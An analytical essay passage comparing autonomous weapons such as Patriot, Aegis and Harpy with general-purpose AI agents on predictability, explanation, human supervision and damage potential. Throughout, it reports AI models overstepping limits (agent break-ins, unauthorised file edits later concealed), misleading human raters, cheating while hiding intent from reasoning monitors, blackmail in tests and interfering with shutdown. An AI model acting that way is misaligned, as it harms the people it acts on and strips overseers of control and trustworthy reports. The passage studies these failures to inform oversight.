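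The mistakes of learned systems can also look strange to people. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The networks generally identified ordinary objects about as well as people did. Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but people still learn about such errors mainly by finding an input that causes one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the more ordinary example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. That error is easy to understand afterwards, but to predict it, a commander would have had to suspect that the background mattered.

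Colijn and Podar therefore reject the assumption, which they find in an earlier draft of the UN text, that testing ensures predictability. They argue that nobody understands or controls the inner workings of learned systems, and that accuracy also falls as conditions change, for instance when an army adopts new uniforms. This goes a little too far. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because its effects on past patients were good evidence of how it would affect similar patients. Tests of a learned system are likewise good evidence of how it will behave in similar conditions, but weak evidence of how it will behave in different ones, and it is hard to say which differences matter without understanding the system.

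Holland Michel later took a bleaker view, saying when UNIDIR released another of his studies that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" fits learned systems better than it fits the Patriot. Tests before the 2003 shootdowns had revealed that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, so that failure was foreseeable.

General-purpose models are in one respect easier to predict than narrow recognition systems. A current model will usually handle an unfamiliar tax question roughly as a well-read colleague would, so a user can predict its behaviour by imagining that colleague. This fails when the model differs from a colleague, as when Mythos 5 took the correct year as a sign that its surroundings were fake. Holland Michel warned in 2020 that learning systems may reach their goals in ways that are not logical or reasonable by human standards.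 Today's models usually seem reasonable, so users have less reason to watch for exceptions.

### The proposal to prohibit unpredictable weapons

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* sets out its May 2021 recommendations to all states. The ICRC recommends expressly prohibiting autonomous weapons whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest. It does not object to all weapons that fire by themselves. Clubic reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit in the ICRC's legal department, told Le Monde that warships' missile defences have operated autonomously for decades, far from civilians, and comply with the laws of war.

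The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. They have to make these judgements before an attack, but the ICRC (2026) states in a position paper that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the ICRC contrasts this with a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path. The contrast is fair but limited, since artillery crews don't know exactly whom a shell will hit either, though they do choose the place and time.

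Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is enough, and their case is reasonable. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit may not use it, whether the unpredictability comes from a spring, a faulty program or a neural network. A separate ban on unpredictable weapons could then be redundant or, if loosely worded, could prohibit useful weapons.

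The weakness of that case is that existing law does not specify how much predictability is enough, and each state reviews its own weapons, often in secret. The ICRC's proposal also leaves the threshold open, because it relies on the word "sufficiently". Holland Michel's 2020 study recommended standard metrics for grading predictability, according to the summary in *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. Without such metrics, a state that accepted the ban could still declare all its own weapons predictable.

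The question came before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that early that year some participants complained that the draft omitted agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and that one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. According to a UN transcript, the expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

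Clubic reports that 95 of the convention's 128 states supported a treaty at the conference. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. On the last day, Russia demanded that the final text drop any reference to negotiating a binding treaty, and the other states gave way because the convention works by consensus. The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes this as opening formal negotiations, although the text no longer contained the word "negotiation". Anews reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol, while Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) stresses that the eventual rules could be optional.

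In its response, quoted by ABC Color, the ICRC said that concern about autonomous weapons had grown during 2026 as AI systems showed their potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. The ICRC's argument reverses the usual analogy by using the behaviour of AI in general as a reason to regulate weapons. The inference holds for a future weapon that contains a general-purpose model, but not for Harpy, which cannot do what the agents in those incidents did.

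### Could a general-purpose model meet the standard?

Technical predictability is the easier half to assess, at least for a well-defined task. A developer can measure how often a model extracts the right figure from an invoice and check whether it stays as accurate in use. An open-ended task such as "help this customer" has no written design to compare the result with, so "functions as designed" has no exact meaning there.

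Many models also choose each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Developers can reduce this variation, but even a repeatable answer can be hard to predict. For example, a model might delete a certain document every time it receives it, and its user may have no warning before the first time.

Operational predictability is much harder to achieve with agents. If a user can predict each of an agent's actions with 95% probability, and the predictions are independent, she has only about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of predicting 50 actions in a row. People use agents largely because they do not want to work out the steps themselves. The person who asked OpenAI's agent for figures on skin medicines did not know which computers it would contact, and it contacted one it had no right to enter. A rule requiring users to know in advance what the system will act on, and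 when and where, would therefore exclude nearly every useful agent.

That rule would be excessive for a system that drafts letters, because a bad letter does less harm than a missile and someone can read it before it goes out. The ICRC's treatment of ship defences suggests a better version. The ICRC accepts these defences because of where they operate, even though the crew may not know which missile they will fire at next. Similarly, an agent that can only read one folder and write drafts to another has predictable effects, although nobody can predict the wording of the drafts. It could meet the standard if its restrictions held. An agent with a command line, passwords and an internet connection could not meet it at present, because its user cannot list what it might do.

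### Finding the cause of an accident

After Dhahran, auditors traced the failure to how Patriot's software converted its clock count, and corrected code removed the fault. Investigators of the Tornado shootdown could read the criteria the aircraft had met. Such explanations also support predictions, because anyone who understands them can say when else the same thing would happen.

A weapons accident can be hard to investigate even when the weapon's code is readable. Most accidents have several causes, some of them in training and command, and the code may be secret. Evidence can also be scarce. A loitering munition destroys itself along with its target, and American Patriot crews in 1991 operated without the recorders that Israeli crews used.

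When a learned system misbehaves, there is usually no faulty line of code to find, but developers can often say which change in training came before the problem. After an update made GPT-4o flattering, OpenAI said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The company fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version, not by finding and deleting the part of the network that produced flattery.

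If developers have no good earlier version, they train the model further and then sample its behaviour to see whether the fault has become rarer. OpenAI and Apollo's training against covert actions made them much rarer in o3, but the remaining rate of 0.4% is still 4,000 cases per million comparable situations. Further training can also cause new faults, as can corrections to ordinary code. Engineers can trace which parts of a program depend on a line they changed, but a network uses the same weights for every task, so they have to test it again.

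Investigators of AI incidents can load the same weights, supply the same text and run the model again hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. This gives them a great advantage over investigators of a missile strike, who cannot fly the spent missile again. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they ran different versions of their blackmail scenarios. The replay is only approximate if an agent was dealing with live websites or other agents, because investigators may be unable to restore those as they were.

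### Written reasoning as evidence

Unlike missiles, many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In 2025 OpenAI tested how well a second model could detect cheating by an agent on programming tasks. This monitor caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the agent's actions, and 95% when it could also read the agent's reasoning. Such records also help explain real incidents afterwards. METR relied on them to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

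A model's reasoning can reveal differences between cases that look alike from outside. In the break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026, the reasoning showed that Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, whereas Mythos 5 had persuaded itself that everything was staged. The first case calls for training the model to stop, and the second for making it better at judging whether its situation is real.

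However, the reasoning is also an output of training, and it may omit what influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answers to exam questions and selecting the cases in which a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another 2025 study, OpenAI penalised an agent for writing about its intention to cheat, and the agent often kept cheating without mentioning it. Developers who train a model not to express such intentions can therefore lose evidence of the misbehaviour without stopping it.

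Defenders of written reasoning reply that a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but may be unable to carry out a long plan without recording intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. This is a good answer for the most elaborate misconduct, but models will probably be able to do more without writing as they improve.

The "monitorability" of a model's reasoning is how well someone reading it can detect the behaviour they are looking for. In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of tests for monitorability and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In September 2026 it reported that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had declined. This report is more believable because the company had little to gain from it. Monitors may still catch a good deal, and one model does not establish a trend. But the decline makes written reasoning a less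 secure advantage of AI models over missiles, since a Patriot battery's source code does not become harder to read when the interceptor improves.

### Evidence from inside the network

Investigators can also study a model's internal activity directly, an approach called interpretability. Some of the strongest evidence so far comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of the model occasionally broke rules and concealed it. In one case, the model found a way to edit files without permission and then kept its changes out of the project's history. Researchers examined the internal activity during such episodes and found patterns they associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

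Finding such a pattern shows only a correlation. In another study from the same month, Anthropic researchers tested for causation. They identified patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to emotion concepts, without claiming that the model feels anything. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model used blackmail more often in a test scenario and cheated more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. In some runs, the model cheated more while its written reasoning remained composed, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the cause.

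A comparable experiment on a missile's target profile is impossible, but it is also unnecessary because engineers can read the profile. For learned systems, the results are encouraging but incomplete. Researchers name a pattern after the text that tends to activate it, so a pattern named for concealment might also appear when a model reads about concealment or decides against it. Researchers also mostly look for traits they already suspect, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. These methods can strengthen an explanation of one incident, but they do not yet give operators a reliable account of the conditions under which the system will fail, which Scharre says they need.

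Limited access to records also makes behaviour harder to explain. Developers hold the full records, and most of the evidence about the leading commercial models comes from them. A hospital whose agent deleted patient files might have a log of its commands and a summary of its reasoning, but no view of its internal activity. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a legal duty to make autonomous weapons explicable, and notes that civilian rules on automated data processing already impose such duties, including towards people who suffer harm. For weapons, the duty would prohibit some kinds of system. Requiring a complete explanation would also prohibit every current general-purpose model, but developers could now meet a narrower duty to preserve the weights, inputs and reasoning after a serious incident and to let independent investigators rerun the model.

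## Human supervision and the power to stop

To prevent accidents, armed forces usually rely on a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. In four American shootdowns between 1988 and 2024, someone had the authority to prevent or call off the launch but did not do so in time.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs those minutes from witness accounts and the ship's data tapes.

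The Aegis radar detected the airliner at a range of 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. About three minutes later, the sailor responsible for identification reported a possible F-14 fighter after seeing a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Aircraft send such codes automatically in reply to a radio query from the ship. His equipment accepted replies only from one area, which he had to move by hand, and he left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, and the ship's main combat computer never linked it to the airliner.

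The F-14 label spread through the control room, and an operator attached it to the aircraft's symbol on a large screen. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor checked the published flight schedule to see whether the aircraft was an airliner but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone and Flight 655 was late.

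In the last minute before the launch, the officer who kept track of air contacts called out repeatedly that the aircraft was losing height. By then, the crew's picture of the aircraft had little in common with the data in their own computers:

| | Ship's computers | Crew members' reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | An ordinary code, the same throughout | A military code linked to F-14s |
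| Altitude near launch | 12,000 to 13,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed near launch | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

Fogarty's team could not fully explain the false altitude. The officer may have misread range as altitude on his display. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, so at least one witness seems to have remembered the fall as part of the approach.

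Captain Will Rogers could have stopped the engagement at any point, because he turned the firing key himself. He had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire. About three minutes before the launch, an officer told him it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. His air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a display in front of him, but passed on what he heard from others without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them", he told the investigators. The captain of another American ship, USS *Sides*, had judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew thought it was civilian. The admiral in command of the force, aboard a third ship, agreed to the engagement on condition that the *Vincennes* first warn the aircraft, but he had no time to verify its reports. The warnings went out on distress frequencies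 that the airliner's pilots were probably not monitoring.

Aegis therefore did not act as an autonomous weapon that day. The report concludes that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of information. The system's design was still not faultless, since the large screens he relied on could not show altitude as it changed.

The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, arguing that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and that this one had ignored every warning while heading straight for a ship already in a fight. If Crowe was right, accurate reports from the crew would probably not have saved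 the airliner. Both men, who were judging their own armed forces, approved the finding that Rogers had acted reasonably.

### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The first Patriot shootdown happened in Kuwait just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew believed the classification, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. A minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British parliament, adds that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, so it could not respond to the battery's query.

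The crew could have held fire, but they had little information to check the computer's report against. FlightGlobal reports that vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf and that its operators were newly trained. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the British inquiry's contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its usual links to other units, not that a machine was choosing its own targets. A headquarters with a wider view of the airspace might have recognised the Tornado.

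After this accident, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Hawley recounts that batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could select a target but could not attack until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending in central Iraq. The tactical director, who was running the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either didn't know that the batteries below him were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A target was already selected, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18.

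The director could have stopped the engagement by leaving the launchers on standby. Patriot crews can also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. He doubts that the crew ever knew they had fired at a jet.

Accounts differ on what the computer had detected. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, using its own seeker to search for a missile, found the F-18 instead. CNA (2018), a report from a research organisation that analyses American military operations, says that Patriot misclassified the jet itself. The difference affects what a more careful supervisor could have done. In CNA's version, a radar aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, so the operator could have found the mistake by comparing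 the two tracks. In Hawley's, the false track matched no aircraft, so the operator would have had to suspect that nothing was there.

Either way, the precaution contributed to the accident. Commanders were using a switch meant for preparing a launcher as the last human approval before an attack. As a result, an order to get ready, which would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, had the effect of an order to fire.

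By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft, which matches the 18% rate given by the US Army Research Laboratory. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. But the operators were not well prepared for that role. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

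### USS Gettysburg

The *Gettysburg* case is recent enough to test whether the US Navy had solved these problems. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet, and both crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. According to the Marine Corps Times account of the Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

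The ship's systems had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook at least one for an anti-ship cruise missile. The guess was plausible, since Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. But the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the identification equipment had been failing for weeks. The crew wrongly believed both were working. Some also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

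The ship's captain could have prevented the launch, but the investigators found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain a clear picture of it. After the first missile, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cancel the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. Such an order would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it could have mattered for the other two.

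In a summary reproduced in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup means telling a superior, firmly enough to be heard, that they are about to make a mistake. The cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time under way. One official complained that their group exercise had lasted only two days, which was too short to try something, see it fail and try something else.

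These findings are about people and faulty equipment, and nothing in them suggests that an automatic mode chose the targets. People can be too quick to blame automation when a modern air defence hits the wrong aircraft. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down American fighters over Kuwait. The first accounts blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but later reports said that a pilot had shot them down, so it would have been premature to count the incident as a failure of automated weapons.

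### Why supervisors miss errors

The Patriot shootdowns led Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, to ask Hawley's laboratory, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley's answer is discouraging. Sustained attention is tiring, and people do it badly when nothing happens for long periods. When a system is nearly always right, its operators also come to see checking it as a waste of effort. And because they no longer do the task themselves, they are slower to notice a problem and to take over once they have noticed it.

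Automation can therefore make the operator's training more demanding, although organisations often expect the opposite. While an operator who fires manually needs to know the procedure, a supervisor of an automatic system needs to understand it well enough to recognise when it is wrong, and has few real cases to learn from. Simulators help, but Hawley notes that the extreme situations in which human skill matters most are the hardest to simulate.

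We can't judge a supervised system by the machine's error rate alone, because the supervisor may catch a smaller share of errors when they become rare. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error in a fraction *q* of its decisions, and its supervisor catches a fraction *c* of those errors. The rate of errors that get through is *q*(1 − *c*). To use invented figures, if *q* is 1 in 100 and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors, one decision in 1,000 goes wrong. If engineers then reduce *q* to 1 in 1,000, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees an error, catches only half of them, one decision in 2,000 goes wrong. The machine's error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, but the rate of errors that get through has only halved.

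When *c* falls to zero, human supervision is only nominal. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials were content with "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated weapon with an undertrained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

The Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong, but the *Vincennes* crew overlooked correct information from theirs. Telling operators to be more sceptical of their machines would have helped the Patriot crews and might have done harm on the *Vincennes*. Hawley wants crews to learn through difficult practice cases when to trust a particular system and when to check it. He also accepts that too much human involvement can be dangerous, because operators who insist on approving each shot will be overwhelmed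 if many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

After 2003, the Army added oversight to its firing decisions, included similar incidents in training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, that crews still moved on before they became proficient, and that incidents of the same kind still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. His evidence comes mostly from one weapon and one army, but research on aircraft cockpits and other automated systems points the same way.

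### Control before the final decision

If people are poor at supervising the last few seconds before an attack, it may be better to exercise control earlier. CNA argues that UN talks on autonomous weapons have focused too much on whether a human approves the final attack. The human judgment that governments want to preserve is fallible at that moment. In Afghanistan, American troops mistook civilians for fighters in about half of the incidents in which they caused civilian casualties.

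CNA identifies other points at which somebody could have prevented the F-18 shootdown. Planners chose where to put the batteries and did not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. The radar aircraft's crew did not work with the batteries to build a shared picture of the sky. Patriot's operators had not been following the air traffic before the alarm because their training put little emphasis on it. Nobody consulted a higher headquarters that might have known more. A return corridor would have protected the pilot even if the tactical director had given the same order.

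CNA's best evidence for this approach comes from Afghanistan after 2009. Commanders there began to study normal civilian life in an area before an operation and to position troops so that they were less likely to need heavy weapons. This left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties caused by international forces fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. Much else changed in those years, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the fall was due to planning.

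One study of a single period of the war in Afghanistan found that the rate of incidents with civilian casualties was ten times as high for drones as for manned aircraft. This was so even though drones have good cameras and precise weapons, and their crews can watch a target for hours. CNA attributes the difference to complicated chains of command and to information that did not reach the people who needed it.

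In 2010, a drone followed a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video told the drone's crew that children were present, but the crew did not tell the troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. A human made every decision and the people in charge had plenty of time, but nobody had told them about the children.

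The Uruzgan attack is also a reason not to neglect the final decision. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they noticed people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. The attack would have been worse if they had been unable to stop, so frequent human error at the last moment doesn't mean that nobody needs to be there. CNA wants negotiators to focus on outcomes, and suggests that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. If autonomous weapons do so less often, using them might even be a legal precaution. That test would be sensible if there were enough engagements to measure the rates.

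### People who supervise agents

A programmer supervising a coding agent has a job that resembles the one Hawley described. She watches mostly correct work and has to notice the rare harmful step, such as one that would delete a database. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

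That number alone cannot prove that approval has become a formality, though it is often taken as proof. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and two reviewers each approve 93. A reviewer who refuses seven at random has a 7% chance of catching the harmful one, while a reviewer who refuses the harmful one and six unnecessary ones catches it every time. To tell them apart, a company has to insert harmful requests deliberately and count how many each reviewer refuses, much as Hawley would test a crew with difficult cases.

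More encouragingly, Anthropic also reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop while still paying some attention. However, Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the finding doesn't show whether users interrupted at the dangerous moments.

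OpenAI's figures suggest that people still have a good deal to do. In September 2026 it announced that its systems could carry out research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported that month. Stepping in that often keeps supervisors in practice. The conditions Hawley describes become more likely as the need for intervention falls to one task in 100 or 1,000 and the remaining errors become harder to spot.

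Supervision is harder with AI agents because one person may start many of them, whereas a Patriot crew supervises one battery. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the title of a 2026 paper, describes the problem. If each of *n* agents needs a review every *m* minutes, and a review takes *r* minutes, the work requires *nr*/*m* people. Ten agents that each need a five-minute review every 20 minutes therefore require 2.5 people who do nothing else. A lone supervisor has to slow the agents down, let some of their work through unread, or skim all of it. Skimming is probably the most tempting, because her name still appears on every approval.

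People at a large developer cannot read every run, even afterwards. OpenAI found the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics service by reviewing billions of runs. At one minute per run, reading one billion would take 16.7 million hours, or more than 8,000 people working full-time for a year. Software therefore has to select what people see. This can work well, but it puts the human reviewer in the position of Rogers's adviser, who heard reports about the aircraft and did not look at the data. A user who reads an agent's summary of its work instead of the changes it made is in the same position on a smaller scale.

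Ambiguous orders can also cause trouble with agents. The launchers in Iraq fired because an order had a different effect in automatic mode, and agents have similar modes. Suppose a user switches off approvals to save time, forgets this an hour later and writes, "Get the new version ready for customers." She may only want the agent to prepare the files, but an agent with permission to publish might reasonably publish them.

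But supervising a general-purpose AI agent is often easier than the weapons analogy suggests. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he believed that waiting might kill his crew. Most of an agent's work can wait until the next morning. A company can make the agent stop for review before it sends a payment, and if the reviewer is asleep, the main consequence is delay. Software can also make changes easy to reverse. These advantages shrink when companies use agents for their speed, for instance to respond to a cyberattack.

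CNA's argument is especially useful for AI agents. A developer can decide in advance to give an agent access to only a copy of a database, and then no longer depends on someone noticing a destructive command among hundreds of harmless ones. Limits on passwords, spending and network access serve the same purpose as a return corridor, provided that somebody sets them correctly.

### When the system responds to its supervisor

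A missile battery does not change its behavior when people supervise it. Patriot would have classified the Tornado by the same criteria whoever was watching, or if nobody was. Its crews could become complacent, but the battery did nothing to cause this. A general-purpose AI model may behave differently under supervision, both because training can shape it around what supervisors approve and because it can take them into account while it works.

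The effect of training is easier to demonstrate. If people reward the answers they judge to be correct, a model can earn more reward by being correct more often or by being more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about long texts and with programming problems. They trained models on rewards meant to reflect human approval, without telling them to mislead anyone, and then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The models became no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

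The models in that study are now old, reviewers with more time or better tools would have done better, and developers also use rewards that do not depend on human opinion. But the experiment revealed a problem that experience with Patriot could not have. In the formula *q*(1 − *c*), boredom and poor training can lower a battery crew's *c*. With a model, the training meant to reduce *q* can also lower *c*, by teaching the model which errors people overlook.

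A model can also change its behaviour in response to supervision, as models that recognise tests sometimes do. The most direct challenge to a supervisor would be to resist being switched off, and the history of the Patriot missile system provides no evidence on whether AI models would do this. In experiments published since 2025, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Critics attribute much of this result to ambiguous instructions, because the models interfered far less when told clearly that shutdown took priority over the task.

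A model's ability to respond can also make it easier to supervise. When the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, Patriot could not warn him that this would cause an immediate launch. A language model in a similar position could warn him and ask whether he intended to launch. It could explain why it had classified an object as a missile and mention that another source reported a friendly jet. It could also decline an order that seemed to be based on a mistake. Good subordinates do the same, and the Navy found that those on the *Gettysburg* did too little of this.

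There is some evidence that AI agents stop to ask for clarification in ordinary work. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Developers may be able to train a model to notice its own uncertainty at any hour, which would help because no training can keep a person vigilant for 24 hours.

This will not catch every error, because a model asks only when it recognises that something is unclear. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether the internet it was attacking was real, confidently reached the wrong answer, and did not ask. A model's explanation can also be persuasive but false. A model that can decline mistaken orders may also decline correct ones, including an order to stop. Developers can reduce the risk of it refusing to stop by putting the power to stop it in separate software that works without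 its cooperation.

Questions also use up the supervisor's attention. An agent that asks about every step gives its user hundreds of requests to approve, and she will soon approve them without reading them. An agent that asks only about the steps that matter is much easier to supervise, but its own judgment determines which steps a person sees.

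## How far a failure spreads before it is stopped

People who react too late to prevent a failure can often still limit it. An air-defence battery that has begun firing at the wrong aircraft will run out of missiles within minutes, even if its crew do nothing. Software agents have no similar supply to run out of, but most of their actions do far less harm than a missile.

### The parts of damage potential

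Scharre starts with a system's inherent hazard, which depends on its task and surroundings. A weapon armed with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and a self-driving car is more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track. Damage potential also depends on how long a failure goes uncorrected, how fast the weapon attacks, what ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Armed forces must then add up the damage potential of all systems of the same type operating at once, because a software flaw in one is probably present in the others.

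Scharre describes these parts in words, but a simple formula can combine them:

expected harm = *n* × min(*m*, *r* × *t*) × *p* × *h*

Here *n* is the number of failing systems, *m* is the ammunition each one carries, *r* is the number of attacks each makes per minute, and *t* is the number of minutes until someone stops them. Each system makes min(*m*, *r* × *t*) attacks, the smaller of the two quantities, because it stops when it runs out of ammunition or when someone intervenes, whichever comes first. *p* is the chance that an attack hits something it should not, and *h* is the harm if it does. Reach has no symbol of its own because it determines what the weapon can hit, which affects *p* and *h*.

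The time until correction, *t*, includes the time people need to work out what is wrong, so it can be long even when everyone reacts immediately. In Scharre's example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, several automatic safety systems and the operators responded within 13 seconds. But a pressure valve had stuck open and its indicator light had failed, so the operators did not discover the open valve for two hours and 20 minutes.

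The formula also leaves out some harm. A malfunctioning weapon that doesn't respond to commands can disrupt a military operation without attacking anything, because everyone has to stay away from it, as they would from a minefield. Scharre credits this point to John Borrie, a researcher on weapons safety.

### Four weapons with the same seeker

Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons to show how much these quantities matter. Two of them, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, exist, and the other two are hypothetical reusable drones. He supposes that all four have the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

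| Weapon | Who picks the target | Time it can stay in the air | Wrong targets before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person, for each attack | Hours | One for each approval |
| Drone that attacks by itself | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

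The HARM can hit the wrong radar only if that radar is within the seeker's narrow field of view during the missile's short flight. After such a mistake, the crew can stop firing. The Harpy searches longer and over a wider area, so it is more likely to find something it should not attack, though each Harpy can still destroy only one target. Its crew can stop further launches, but perhaps not the Harpies already in the air.

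The drone that needs approval to strike can search as widely as the Harpy, but it sends its controllers the position of each radar it finds, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings, and waits. If the controllers notice after one bad strike that the seeker is faulty, they can refuse the next request. The drone that attacks by itself has the same seeker and missiles, but it could roam for thousands of miles and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

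A reusable drone also creates a danger when its seeker works correctly. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force, because it cannot return. But commanders might send a reusable drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If it then identified and destroyed a hostile radar, it could start a war that nobody had decided on.

Scharre's ranking applies to AI agents with little change. The main difference is that an agent's *m* is only a computing budget, which its owner may set very high or forget to set.

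### Nine deaths at Lohatla

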